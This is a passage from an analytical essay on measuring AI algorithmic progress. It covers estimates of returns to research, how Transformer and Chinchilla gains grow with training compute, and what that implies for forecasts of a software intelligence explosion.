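| Computer vision | Training compute | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training samples | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
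| SAT solvers | Running time | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Running time | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

One rate of progress can't determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for r was deliberately vague, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. One data point narrowed this range a great deal, but they point out that it can't show whether the Jones law is the right model.

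All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above it. That estimate is high because effort grew slowly, not because progress was fast. Working backwards from the last column gives growth of only about 9% a year in the number of SAT authors, while the number in computer vision nearly doubled every year. The output figure for SAT solvers is rough. Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a study's finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. If algorithms helped more than hardware, r would be higher.

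Readers can't use the table to rank the four areas by how close they are to a runaway loop, because the unit changes from row to row. Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to any of these areas because the Stockfish data are better. Epoch AI's warning that r = 1 is not an exact threshold for training efficiency also applies to sample efficiency.

### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Using less compute for training does not necessarily increase the number of AI researchers a lab can run. Suppose a lab's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of the same size and quality. The chips can still run only 1,000 copies. If the lab uses the saved compute to train a better model, each copy may do more or better research. The extra research labour depends on how much better the model is, which is a question about φ.

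The vision estimate of 1.44 therefore can't show whether the loop accelerates without a value for φ. The loop accelerates if research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, which makes φ equal to 1, but not if φ is below about 0.7. Davidson and Houlden in effect set φ to 2 when they doubled the vision estimate. Even the low end of their range for this multiplier keeps the product of φ and 1.44 well above 1, but the range isn't based on measurements of how much research AI systems do.

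In reinforcement learning, a sample is one piece of experience, such as one move in a game, and a method is more sample-efficient if it reaches the same score with fewer samples. But a method can halve the number of samples and do twice as much arithmetic on each one, which leaves training compute unchanged. The estimate of 1.58, which is based on sample efficiency, therefore needs one conversion from samples to training compute and another from training compute to research labour. Its data also cover only 2015 to 2019. For SAT solvers and linear programming, efficiency is measured in running time, which is the kind the threshold argument needs, but faster solvers don't supply the labour for AI research.

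In another appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and inference efficiency (efficiency in running a trained model) as separate stocks. Training efficiency combines with training compute to produce capability. Inference efficiency multiplies the chips available for running models. More capable models and more copies of them can each speed up research on both kinds of efficiency.

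This adds a second route to acceleration. Better training makes models more capable, more capable models find ways to run models with less compute, and the extra copies this allows help to improve training. The strength of this route adds to that of the main loop, so their sum can exceed 1 even when the main loop alone does not.

In an invented example, β is 1 for both kinds of research. A 1% rise in training efficiency speeds up both by 0.8%, by making models more capable, and a 1% rise in the effective number of copies speeds up both by 0.3%. The main loop has a strength of 0.8, which is too weak to accelerate. But a 1% rise in training efficiency also eventually raises inference efficiency by 0.8/(1 − 0.3), or 1.14%, and the extra copies add 0.3 × 1.14, or 0.34, to the strength of the loop. The total is 1.14, so progress accelerates. Measuring only training efficiency would miss this,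 even with the right unit.

So far, the second route looks weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and the returns to spending more on their work fell much more slowly. If this pattern holds generally, making models cheaper to run would add more copies, but they would soon have little left to find. But the agents' results come from a single run on one small model.

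## Does an algorithm's gain depend on how large the model is?

Many improvements give the same gain at any model size, but the Transformer, probably the most valuable improvement of the past decade, gives a larger gain in larger models. In experiments on very small language models, it needed about an eighth of the training compute of the network design it replaced. At the scale of models from 2023, it probably reduced the compute needed by a factor of several hundred. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that appears to come from new ideas may come from the Transformer's advantage growing with model size.

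### The gain as a function of compute

Researchers usually give the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as a single number, the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead define it as a function of that compute. If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C and the new method reaches it with C/f(C), the gain at C is f(C).

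The shape of this function depends on how fast each method improves with compute. The part of a method's loss above its floor, called the reducible loss, falls by roughly the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute. Write it as K C^(−a) for the old method and M C^(−b) for the new one, where K and M are constants. The two methods match when

K C^(−a) = M (C/f)^(−b)

and solving for f gives

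f(C) = (K/M)^(1/b) C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The two loss curves are parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If b is larger than a, the new method's line is steeper and the gap between the lines widens. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, the gain grows as the square root of C, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes it ten times as large. If b is smaller than a, the new method's advantage shrinks as compute increases, and it eventually does worse than the old method.

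C in this formula is the old method's compute. Researchers more often know the new model's compute and want to know how much the old method would have needed. The gain grows as the new model's compute raised to the power b/a − 1, which is larger than the power in the formula (1 instead of 0.5 in the example). Both powers describe the same pair of lines, because when the old method's compute rises a hundredfold in the example, the gain and the new method's compute each rise tenfold.

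The gain can also be undefined. If the old method stops improving at some loss, no amount of compute will let it match a new method that reaches a lower loss.

### Transformers and the networks they replaced

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one piece at a time and keep a running memory of it. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A Transformer processes all the pieces at once and compares each with the ones before it.

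Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at eight sizes on web text. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 11.2 million, far fewer than the 1.5 billion in the largest version of GPT-2. They trained a modern Transformer with today's standard components and an older one that uses earlier versions of four of them: how the network represents word order, how it keeps its internal values in a workable range, the function inside its layers, and the schedule for shrinking the updates during training.

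They took care to tune the designs equally. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, depends on the network, so they searched for it with the same effort at four or more sizes of each design and used the trend to set it for the other sizes. They gave the LSTM a single layer, which earlier work had found best at around 10 million parameters. They also turned off dropout, a standard way to stop LSTMs memorising small data sets, because it worsened results when there was plenty of text. Turning it off lowered the loss of one 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

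The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a stricter loss of 4.4. These losses correspond to perplexities of 200 and 81. A perplexity of 200 means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely options. Extending the trend to the amount of compute that people typically used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

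The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by 14% and 19% respectively. This small difference is enough to explain why the gain grows. With the floor at 1.9, lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 cuts the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, which by the power laws takes 27 times as much compute for the Transformer and 98 times as much for the LSTM. The gain should therefore rise 3.6-fold, from 7.9 to about 28, close to the 29 that Gundlach and colleagues report.

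Epoch AI estimates that the Transformer needs about 3 × 10^16 arithmetic operations to reach the stricter threshold. An LSTM would need nearly 10^18, but the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17. So even the 29-fold figure seems to rely on extending the LSTM's fitted line beyond the data.

The lines for the older and modern Transformers are nearly parallel. All four changes together saved only about a quarter of the compute, a 1.33-fold gain that hardly changed with scale. The difference between two standard training procedures, Adam and stochastic gradient descent, also hardly changed with scale. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test each of the four changes at every size. But if the gain from one of them had depended strongly on scale, the lines for the two Transformers would have spread apart, unless another change cancelled it out.

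Other experiments suggest that slopes change only occasionally. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs. They also cite work from 2017 that found no difference in slope between LSTMs and another recurrent design, and a 2022 translation study that found little difference between pure Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids. The translation result is somewhat awkward for them, because a hybrid that is part LSTM might be expected to have a shallower slope.

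### Is the Transformer's gain sevenfold or sixtyfold?

In the preprint of their study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain over earlier designs at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. In the conference version, they raise the estimate to 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

The larger number is 61, which both versions quote from Hernandez and Brown's work on machine translation. It applies to one translation test and includes three years of other improvements, because the newer system was a 2017 Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with a 60-fold gain when they compare their own results with earlier work, and that figure seems to come from the translation result. The 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues report for 2017 is close to the translation result, but about eight times the estimate that Ho and colleagues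 made.

Ho and colleagues used an equation that makes the gain almost constant across scales, so they could hardly have found one that grows with scale. The equation lowers the reducible loss of every Transformer by the same proportion, about 5%, and gives Transformers and older networks the same exponents. In the conference version, the gain is 8.4-fold for a model trained with 10^22 operations and 9.6-fold for one trained with 10^25.

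They tested the alternative with three equations that allowed for other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time. These predicted held-out models nearly as well as the preferred equation, so the published results they had collected were not enough to distinguish the two possibilities. One of their tests suggests that something unusual may have happened when the Transformer arrived. When they let the rate of progress change once, the halving times before and after the start of 2017 were very different, while using the other years they tried as the dividing line made only a marginal difference. They caution that the test has little statistical power.

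### Kaplan's recipe and Chinchilla's

The second large improvement that depends on scale is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to increase model size. Under their rule, a lab with 100 times more compute should use about 29 times more parameters and only 3.5 times more text.

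In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and training data should grow equally, so a lab with 100 times more compute should use 10 times more of each. The rule is named after Chinchilla, a model they trained this way. Researchers later traced Kaplan's mistake to three causes: the experimental models were small, the parameter count left out the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, and every run had the same length of warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises.

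Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla law is right, calculated the loss of a model built to Kaplan's recipe, and then worked out how much less compute would reach the same loss if it were divided well between model size and training text. The gain first shrinks as compute grows, because the two recipes nearly coincide at the scale where Kaplan's team had experimented. It then grows, because Kaplan's recipe leaves larger models increasingly short of training text. The gain therefore isn't a simple power of compute.

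According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the recipes are about equally good at 10^20 operations, so a lab working at that scale would have gained almost nothing by switching. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7-fold for 1.3 × 10^22 operations and nearly tenfold for 2 × 10^23. In their preprint, Ho and colleagues calculated a two- to fourfold gain at the scale of the largest models of the time.

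### Rebuilding the total for 2023

With these pieces, Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much more efficient language models had become by 2023, starting from an LSTM of a kind available in 2012. They put a typical leading training run of 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations and multiply three gains at that scale:

| Change | Gain | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to a Transformer built to Kaplan's recipe | 352 | Yes |
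| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
| Later changes to the Transformer | 2.6 | They assume not |

The product is about 3,360, and the first two rows account for 88% of its doublings. The 2.6 combines a gain of 1.33 from the paper's own experiments with a gain of 2 for mixture of experts, taken from other studies. Mixture of experts splits a network into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text.

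At small scale the total is much lower. They multiply the 7.9-fold gain at a loss of 5.3 by published estimates of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better tokenization. The result is about 76, which puts progress on small models over the same years at less than 100-fold.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 ICML conference still gives it. The current version has half that total for 2023, although its gain at small scale is larger (7.9 instead of 6.3). The totals differ because the slopes changed. The Transformer's gain grew 4.1-fold between the two loss thresholds in the first version and grows 3.7-fold in the current one, and extending the lines to 2023 turned this small revision into a factor of two.

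Gundlach and colleagues compare their total gain of 3,360-fold with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues projected. Their total is far closer to that projection than any gain they measured at small scale, but the two numbers estimate different quantities, for three reasons.

The two estimates cover different periods, so the gap between them is wider than it looks from the totals. Ho and colleagues projected their 22,000-fold gain over nine years from 2014, which is about threefold a year. The 3,360-fold gain is spread over eleven years from 2012, which is about 2.1-fold a year.

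Second, the total of 3,360 leaves out better text and better ways of splitting it, although the small-scale total includes them. Ho and colleagues' method can't separate better data from better algorithms, so their figure covers both. Including the missing factors of 3 and 1.6 would raise the reconstruction to about 16,000, if the gains multiply.

The third difference is the size of a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues take theirs from a trend line through Epoch AI's list of notable models, while Ho and colleagues assume that the largest models use 10^25 operations, nearly a thousand times more. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' lines that far would multiply their total by around ten, to above 30,000. Because choices like this can change the total so much, it is only weak support for either estimate that 3,360 and 22,000 are within a factor of seven of each other.

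The reconstruction also gives a rough idea of how much algorithmic efficiency would have grown if compute had stayed constant. Using the first version's figures for 2017 to 2025, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain along the actual path of compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 operations. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so progress would be much slower still if measured from a Transformer.

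In the text of the first version, Gundlach and colleagues gave a gain of only 20-fold at 10^18 operations. Moore's law would give 32-fold over ten years, so they inferred that hardware had improved faster than algorithms for small models. Forethought's figure of 155-fold fits the experiments better, since the measured gain was already 26-fold at about a thirtieth of that compute. A doubling time of 13 months is also faster than Moore's law.

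### How far the lines can stretch

The main weakness of the reconstruction is how far it extrapolates beyond the data. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation from the experiments to 10^23 operations heroic, and notes that the Transformer runs went up to 10^18 operations and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, which would need 352 × 3.7 times as much compute as a 2023 Transformer to match it. That is more than 10^25 operations, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments.

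The LSTM's slope also comes from a narrow range of compute. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the power law only to runs of at least 10^16 operations, and the LSTM runs ended below 10^17. A line spanning eight orders of magnitude is therefore based on less than one order of magnitude of data.

Small changes in the exponents change the estimated gain a lot. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, the gain grows about 200-fold for every six orders of magnitude in the Transformer's compute. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075, the gain would grow only about 28-fold. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, the total for 2023 runs from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, that is 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. The annual rate is less uncertain than the total, but the top of its range is nearly as high as Ho and colleagues'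 estimate.

The Transformer's exponent is better supported than the LSTM's, because other groups have measured it. An independent study that split text the same way found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The DeepMind team got 0.154 using different text, split differently, so exponents from different set-ups are hard to compare. For LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling. They acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every model size might improve the LSTM's slope, and that such a search for Transformers took the field years.

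Large LSTMs may have performed poorly partly because of their training settings, as stochastic gradient descent did. Researchers long thought that procedure was far worse than Adam for Transformers, and in these experiments it did perform very badly when each update used more than 128 passages of text. With 64 passages and other settings from a recent paper, it came within a factor of two of Adam. If better settings also exist for large LSTMs, the true slopes are closer together and the Transformer's gain at scale is smaller than 352.

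The short passages in these experiments may bias the result the other way, since every model saw only 128 tokens at a time. Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may handle long passages better than recurrent networks do, so tests on more than 1,000 tokens might show a larger gain. Labs train current models on passages far longer than 128 tokens, so the Transformer's advantage for those models could be greater than these experiments suggest.

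The gain from mixture of experts may not be a constant 2-fold either. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute. It is 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other, so they disagree about its size, with the larger estimate at the smaller scale. Gundlach and colleagues respond that the better ways of scaling these models are recent and fall outside the years they cover. If so, a 2-fold gain may be right for 2023 but too low for models trained since.

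Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, because loss is hard to compare between models that learned from different text. A large comparison they cite found that most common collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the makers of the best collection in it report a tenfold gain. Data could also change the slopes, since in theory choosing the right examples can make loss fall faster than any power law. Forethought mentions a paper that found the opposite for filtering, which helped at small scale but was worse than no filtering at large scale.

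Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its article even though training compute hardly grew. It considers better data a more likely reason than old algorithms becoming more useful at larger scale. More generally, it thinks both contribute to progress, but that neither fully explains the numbers.

### Sorting improvements by the compute they need

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already divided improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help by about the same factor at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or even hurt at small scale but help a lot at large scale. The estimates below come mostly from published results, except for the last row, which comes from the paper's own experiments.

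| Improvement | What it does | Group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes a whole passage at once | Compute-dependent | 20 to 50 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each piece of text with only some of the earlier ones | Compute-dependent | 4.8 to 7 |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each piece of text | Compute-dependent | About 7 |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory the network needs | Compute-dependent | About 1 in training |
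| Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention together | Steadies training, represents word order better and speeds up the arithmetic | Compute-independent | 3.5 |

The comparison for the Transformer uses the training compute reported in the paper that introduced it. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 operations and did at least as well as an earlier translation system that took 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold reduction. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 operations, against 1.2 × 10^21 for a system of similar quality, a 52-fold reduction. The second comparison somewhat overstates the Transformer's gain because the older system was an ensemble of networks that each had to be trained. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77-fold for 2017 is a little above this range.

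Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. The compute-independent improvements helped at both, with a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. This is consistent with compute-dependent improvements helping more as models grow, but neither model was large enough to show a gain from them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, one of the researchers, says the test model had about 165 million parameters. He acknowledges that they sorted the improvements into the two groups by combining their experiments with published work, without testing each improvement across many scales.

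Gundlach and colleagues measured smaller gains for some of the same components. They found that rotary position encoding gave a 1.44-fold gain over the original Transformer's method, while Sanderson and colleagues had found 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the number of operations. If compute means operations, as it does in the definition of algorithmic efficiency, some of the 3.5-fold gain may not count.

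Sanderson and colleagues put improvements in the compute-dependent group for different reasons. The Transformer's gain in training clearly grows with compute, unlike that of multi-query attention or sparse attention. Multi-query attention has no gain in training at any scale, but they include it because memory becomes a bottleneck in large models. They include sparse attention because its main benefit is on very long passages, which usually need a lot of compute.

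Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is a continuum, and Josephson says the reality is messier than the two categories. He still estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, compared with the 88% that follows from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. The two groups of researchers agree on the pattern, but they used different lists of improvements, and neither measured the gain directly at the scale of the largest models. Doing so for the Transformer would require training a very large LSTM. The fitted slopes imply that an LSTM matching a 2023 Transformer would need as much compute as the 10^25-operation models that Ho and colleagues took as the frontier in 2024.

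## If a gain appears only because models grew, is it a return to research?

A gain that appears only because models grew is a return to research in the sense that somebody first had to find the method. But most arguments about a runaway loop assume that training compute has stopped growing, in which case the gain would stop growing too. Past estimates of r come from years when compute grew about fourfold annually, so they may include a good deal of this kind of gain. For language models, removing it could cut r nearly in half.

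### One design, three rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and raises the training compute 4.1-fold each time, the historical trend for notable models. The algorithm stays the same, so there is no algorithmic progress in the ordinary sense.

The measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. With an LSTM as the reference, the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year, because a Transformer pulls further ahead of an LSTM as both get more compute. With an ordinary Transformer as the reference, the gain stays at 2-fold and doesn't grow. This assumes that the gain from mixture of experts is constant, which may not hold at larger scales. With a Transformer built to Kaplan's recipe as the reference, the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive for that recipe implies that the gain grows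 by about 55% a year at the scale of 2023, and faster at larger scales.

The choice of reference algorithm changes how much of the improvement in models is credited to algorithms, but not how much the models improve. Measured against the ordinary Transformer, effective compute grows 4.1-fold a year, entirely because of growth in compute. Measured against the LSTM, it grows 6.7-fold, and the additional factor of 1.63 is credited to algorithms. A forecaster could therefore be certain of fast progress relative to an old algorithm and still have no reason to expect any progress over current ones.

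*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, uses a similar case to explain the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found for language models. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A lab that only scaled up would seem to have found a tenfold improvement in seven years, or 39% a year (the essay gives 50%). On this view, the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of the method.

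Model growth alone probably doesn't explain all of the measured gain. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts loss from model size, data and date. If their data had contained a single design at several scales in every year, the fit would have credited all the improvement to compute and found no progress. But when the data mix old and new designs, and compute rises with date, the fit can't easily separate a steeper response to compute from the effect of date. Nobody knows how much of the eight-month figure comes from this. The fixed-threshold method mostly avoids the problem, because the compute an old algorithm needs to reach a chosen score doesn't change.

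### Separating new ideas from the growing payoff of old ones

Let Q stand for what algorithms can achieve at a fixed amount of compute, and suppose the measured gain also rises as a power s of training compute T:

A = Q × T^s

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g_A = g_new + s × g_T

where g_new is the growth rate of Q and g_T is the growth rate of training compute. The first term is progress from new ideas. The second is the growing payoff of ideas that researchers already had.

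For the unchanging Transformer measured against an LSTM, g_new is zero, so s is ln 1.63 / ln 4.1, or about 0.35. The slopes of the loss curves imply similar values of s, 0.33 for an early Transformer and 0.39 for a modern one.

Suppose research input triples every year while the lab scales up, and the research finds nothing. The true return to research is zero, but dividing the growth rates still gives r = ln 1.63 / ln 3, or about 0.44.

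Historical gains came from new ideas as well as growth in compute. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute typical of 2017 and 1,309 times as efficient at the compute typical of 2023, if labs divided that compute well between model size and text. The lead grew 17-fold in six years, or 60% a year. The total gain in their reconstruction was 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The Transformer's initial lead accounts for 6.3 of these, the growth of that lead for 4.1, and later design changes for 1.4. With Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute, the lead in 2023 would have been only 352-fold, so 1.9 of the 4.1 doublings required both more compute and the correction that DeepMind's researchers published in 2022.

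The split can also give a rough correction to the eight-month figure. A halving time of eight months is a growth rate of 1.04 per year in natural logarithms. If that includes all of s × g_T, which is 0.49, new ideas grew at 0.55, a 1.7-fold gain per year, or a doubling every 15 months. With research input tripling, r falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The true correction is probably smaller, because the fit already counts some of the Transformer's steeper slope as compute. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for fixed hardware, in their Forethought paper, was about as large, leaving r at nine-sixteenths of its earlier value.

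The choice of reference model also changes the measured gain from a new idea. An LSTM improves more slowly with compute than a Transformer does, so it needs more than twice the compute to match an idea that doubles a Transformer's efficiency. With s at 0.35, each doubling for the Transformer counts as 1.35 doublings against the LSTM. If new ideas double the Transformer's efficiency every year, r is 0.63 with last year's Transformer as the reference. With the LSTM as the reference, the measured gain is a little over fourfold a year, and r is about 1.3.

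The factor of 1.35 is a change of unit, so it raises the threshold for r as much as it raises r. The contribution from compute growth doesn't cancel like this, so it has to be subtracted.

### What happens when training compute stops growing

Anson Ho argues in the Epoch AI newsletter of February 2026 that r is too high. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for the current rate, it would have grown about a million-fold in that time. But the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks the rest of the gain came from better data and from a few old ideas that became more valuable as models grew.

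As far as Ho knows, no existing model of the loop treats the growth of training runs as a cause of measured algorithmic progress. Some assume that research effort alone produces progress, and others add the compute for experiments, so they credit researchers with gains that came from bigger training runs. This problem is separate from the shortage of chips for experiments. With unlimited compute for experiments, measured progress would still lose the s × g_T contribution once training runs stopped growing.

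Ho makes two corrections to r. Replacing a threefold annual gain with a tenfold one roughly doubles it, and removing the gains from scale lowers it. On balance, Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take the argument to its extreme. The usual model makes capability proportional to effective compute, C = A × T. They compare it with

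C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and algorithms at level 50. Its capability is 50 × 100, or 5,000. Research that raises the algorithms to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising them to 200 does nothing, because the smaller number is still 100. Capability stays at 10,000, the square of T, until the lab gets more chips. If compute then doubles to 200, capability jumps fourfold to 40,000, because the better algorithms were waiting.

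A researcher who didn't know about the ceiling would calculate algorithmic efficiency as C/T, which in this model equals min(A, T). The measurements could look identical whether algorithms were always ahead of compute or always behind it. If algorithms were ahead, measured efficiency would equal T and grow 4.1-fold a year. With research input tripling each year, the estimated r would be about 1.3, above the threshold, even though more research at fixed compute would achieve nothing. If algorithms were behind, measured efficiency would equal A, and the estimated r would be correct until A caught up with T.

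The extreme model also undermines a shortcut for estimating loop strength. It is hard to measure how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency (A), so Cunningham and colleagues assume that it rises as much as it does with training compute. In the extreme model, once algorithms are ahead, a 1% rise in compute raises capability by 2%, but a 1% rise in A doesn't raise it at all.

The evidence suggests a much milder effect than the extreme model, in which s is 1 when algorithms are ahead. An s of 0.35 means that most new ideas still help at fixed compute. But that estimate comes from one design change measured in very small models, and nobody has measured s for the methods labs have adopted since 2023.

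### Would researchers have found other ideas?

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why their extreme model may be too pessimistic. Labs may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. A lab that expects four times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that get the most out of this year's. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing research, could look for methods that work better with a fixed amount of compute, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, in which expected profit influences which technologies inventors work on.

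This question affects the estimate of r as well as the forecast. Efficiency at small scale has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while research input has tripled each year. Dividing the logarithms of those growth factors gives an r of 0.37. But most of that input went to larger models. If the effort aimed at small models grew only 1.5-fold a year, r for that research was 1. Nobody has counted researchers by the size of model they work on, so the estimate of 0.37 could be wrong by that much.

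Ho doubts that good ideas for improving models at fixed compute are easy to find, since somebody would probably have found them already. This argument is weaker if few well-funded people were looking. It still carries some weight because academics and hobbyists have worked on small models for years and have not made faster progress than the large labs.

A second reply is that research deserves some of the credit for s × g_T. Compute growth increased the Transformer's lead, but there would have been no lead without the 2017 research, and the value of s is also a result of research. A lab that expected to keep scaling would be right to count the later gains as part of the return to inventing the Transformer, much as a company counts future sales when it values a patent.

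The same reasoning can also make the outlook for fixed compute worse, because growing compute helps researchers find new ideas as well as exploit old ones. Forethought compares algorithms to a series of pools that open as compute grows. A method that gives a 1.2-fold gain in a small test is easy to miss among the effects of tuning, but may give a clear gain at a larger scale. The correction to Kaplan's recipe is consistent with this. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, researchers found it fairly soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter, and finding it took a set of expensive runs. Ho adds that training on human ratings and training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. If compute stopped growing, g_new would therefore probably fall too, so subtracting s × g_T corrects for only part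 of the difference.

But Forethought also gives a reason for optimism about fixed compute. If each scale has its own pool of ideas, past progress is a poor guide to how many ideas the next pool holds. Automated research would begin at a scale that researchers had only just reached, where much might still be undiscovered. This argument supports wider uncertainty about r in both directions. It is a reason to expect a higher r only if larger scales have richer pools, and the evidence for that is mostly analogy. Human brains, for example, are scaled-up primate brains that can do far more.

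### Gains from data and from recent models

Better data may raise efficiency without any growth in compute. For example, nanochat, a small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold reduction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks this down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering for particular chips and 8-fold from better data.

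Only the total was measured, and the four factors are guesses chosen to fit it. Still, the gain excluding hardware is about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and growing compute can't explain it because the training run shrank. If research input tripled each year, r would be about 0.6. That is higher than the 0.37 from the experiments on small models, probably because nanochat learned from educational web pages, which suit a test of knowledge.

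Some data gains do depend on larger models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took about 3% of the compute to train. Measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed score, this looks like a thirtyfold improvement in efficiency. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and Ho points out that a lab can't use distillation to go beyond the best model it already has. If compute were fixed, distillation would reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without raising the frontier.

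Data that people or AI systems make for training are more promising. Labs spend billions of dollars a year on them, and Surge AI, one supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text is a one-time boost, whereas the supply of data for the later stages of training might keep growing and be possible to automate. If so, a feedback loop through training data could continue at fixed training compute, although nobody has estimated r for it.

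Recent models also seem to have improved without much more compute. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Reasoning models are a large part of the change. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to them was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, but made models much more expensive to run.

This is good evidence that a lab can make progress when its total compute is level, but it is weaker evidence about s, because compute for one stage can grow while the total stays level. Labs train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and they publish little about how much compute it takes. Forethought thinks this training probably depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off far below large ones. Reasoning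 may therefore be a new idea whose benefits are still growing with compute, as the Transformer's did after 2017.

### Two values of r for two questions

The Jones law should describe Q, the part of efficiency that research produces at a given amount of compute. In steady growth, the law then gives

λ/β = g_new / g_I = (g_A − s × g_T) / g_I

This is the value of r for a world with fixed training compute. The historical value, g_A / g_I, is larger whenever s is positive. It measures how much efficiency grew per doubling of research effort while compute grew at its old pace, so it suits forecasts in which staff, spending and compute all continue on trend. It is wrong for forecasts in which automation speeds up research while compute keeps its old pace, because only g_new responds to the extra effort.

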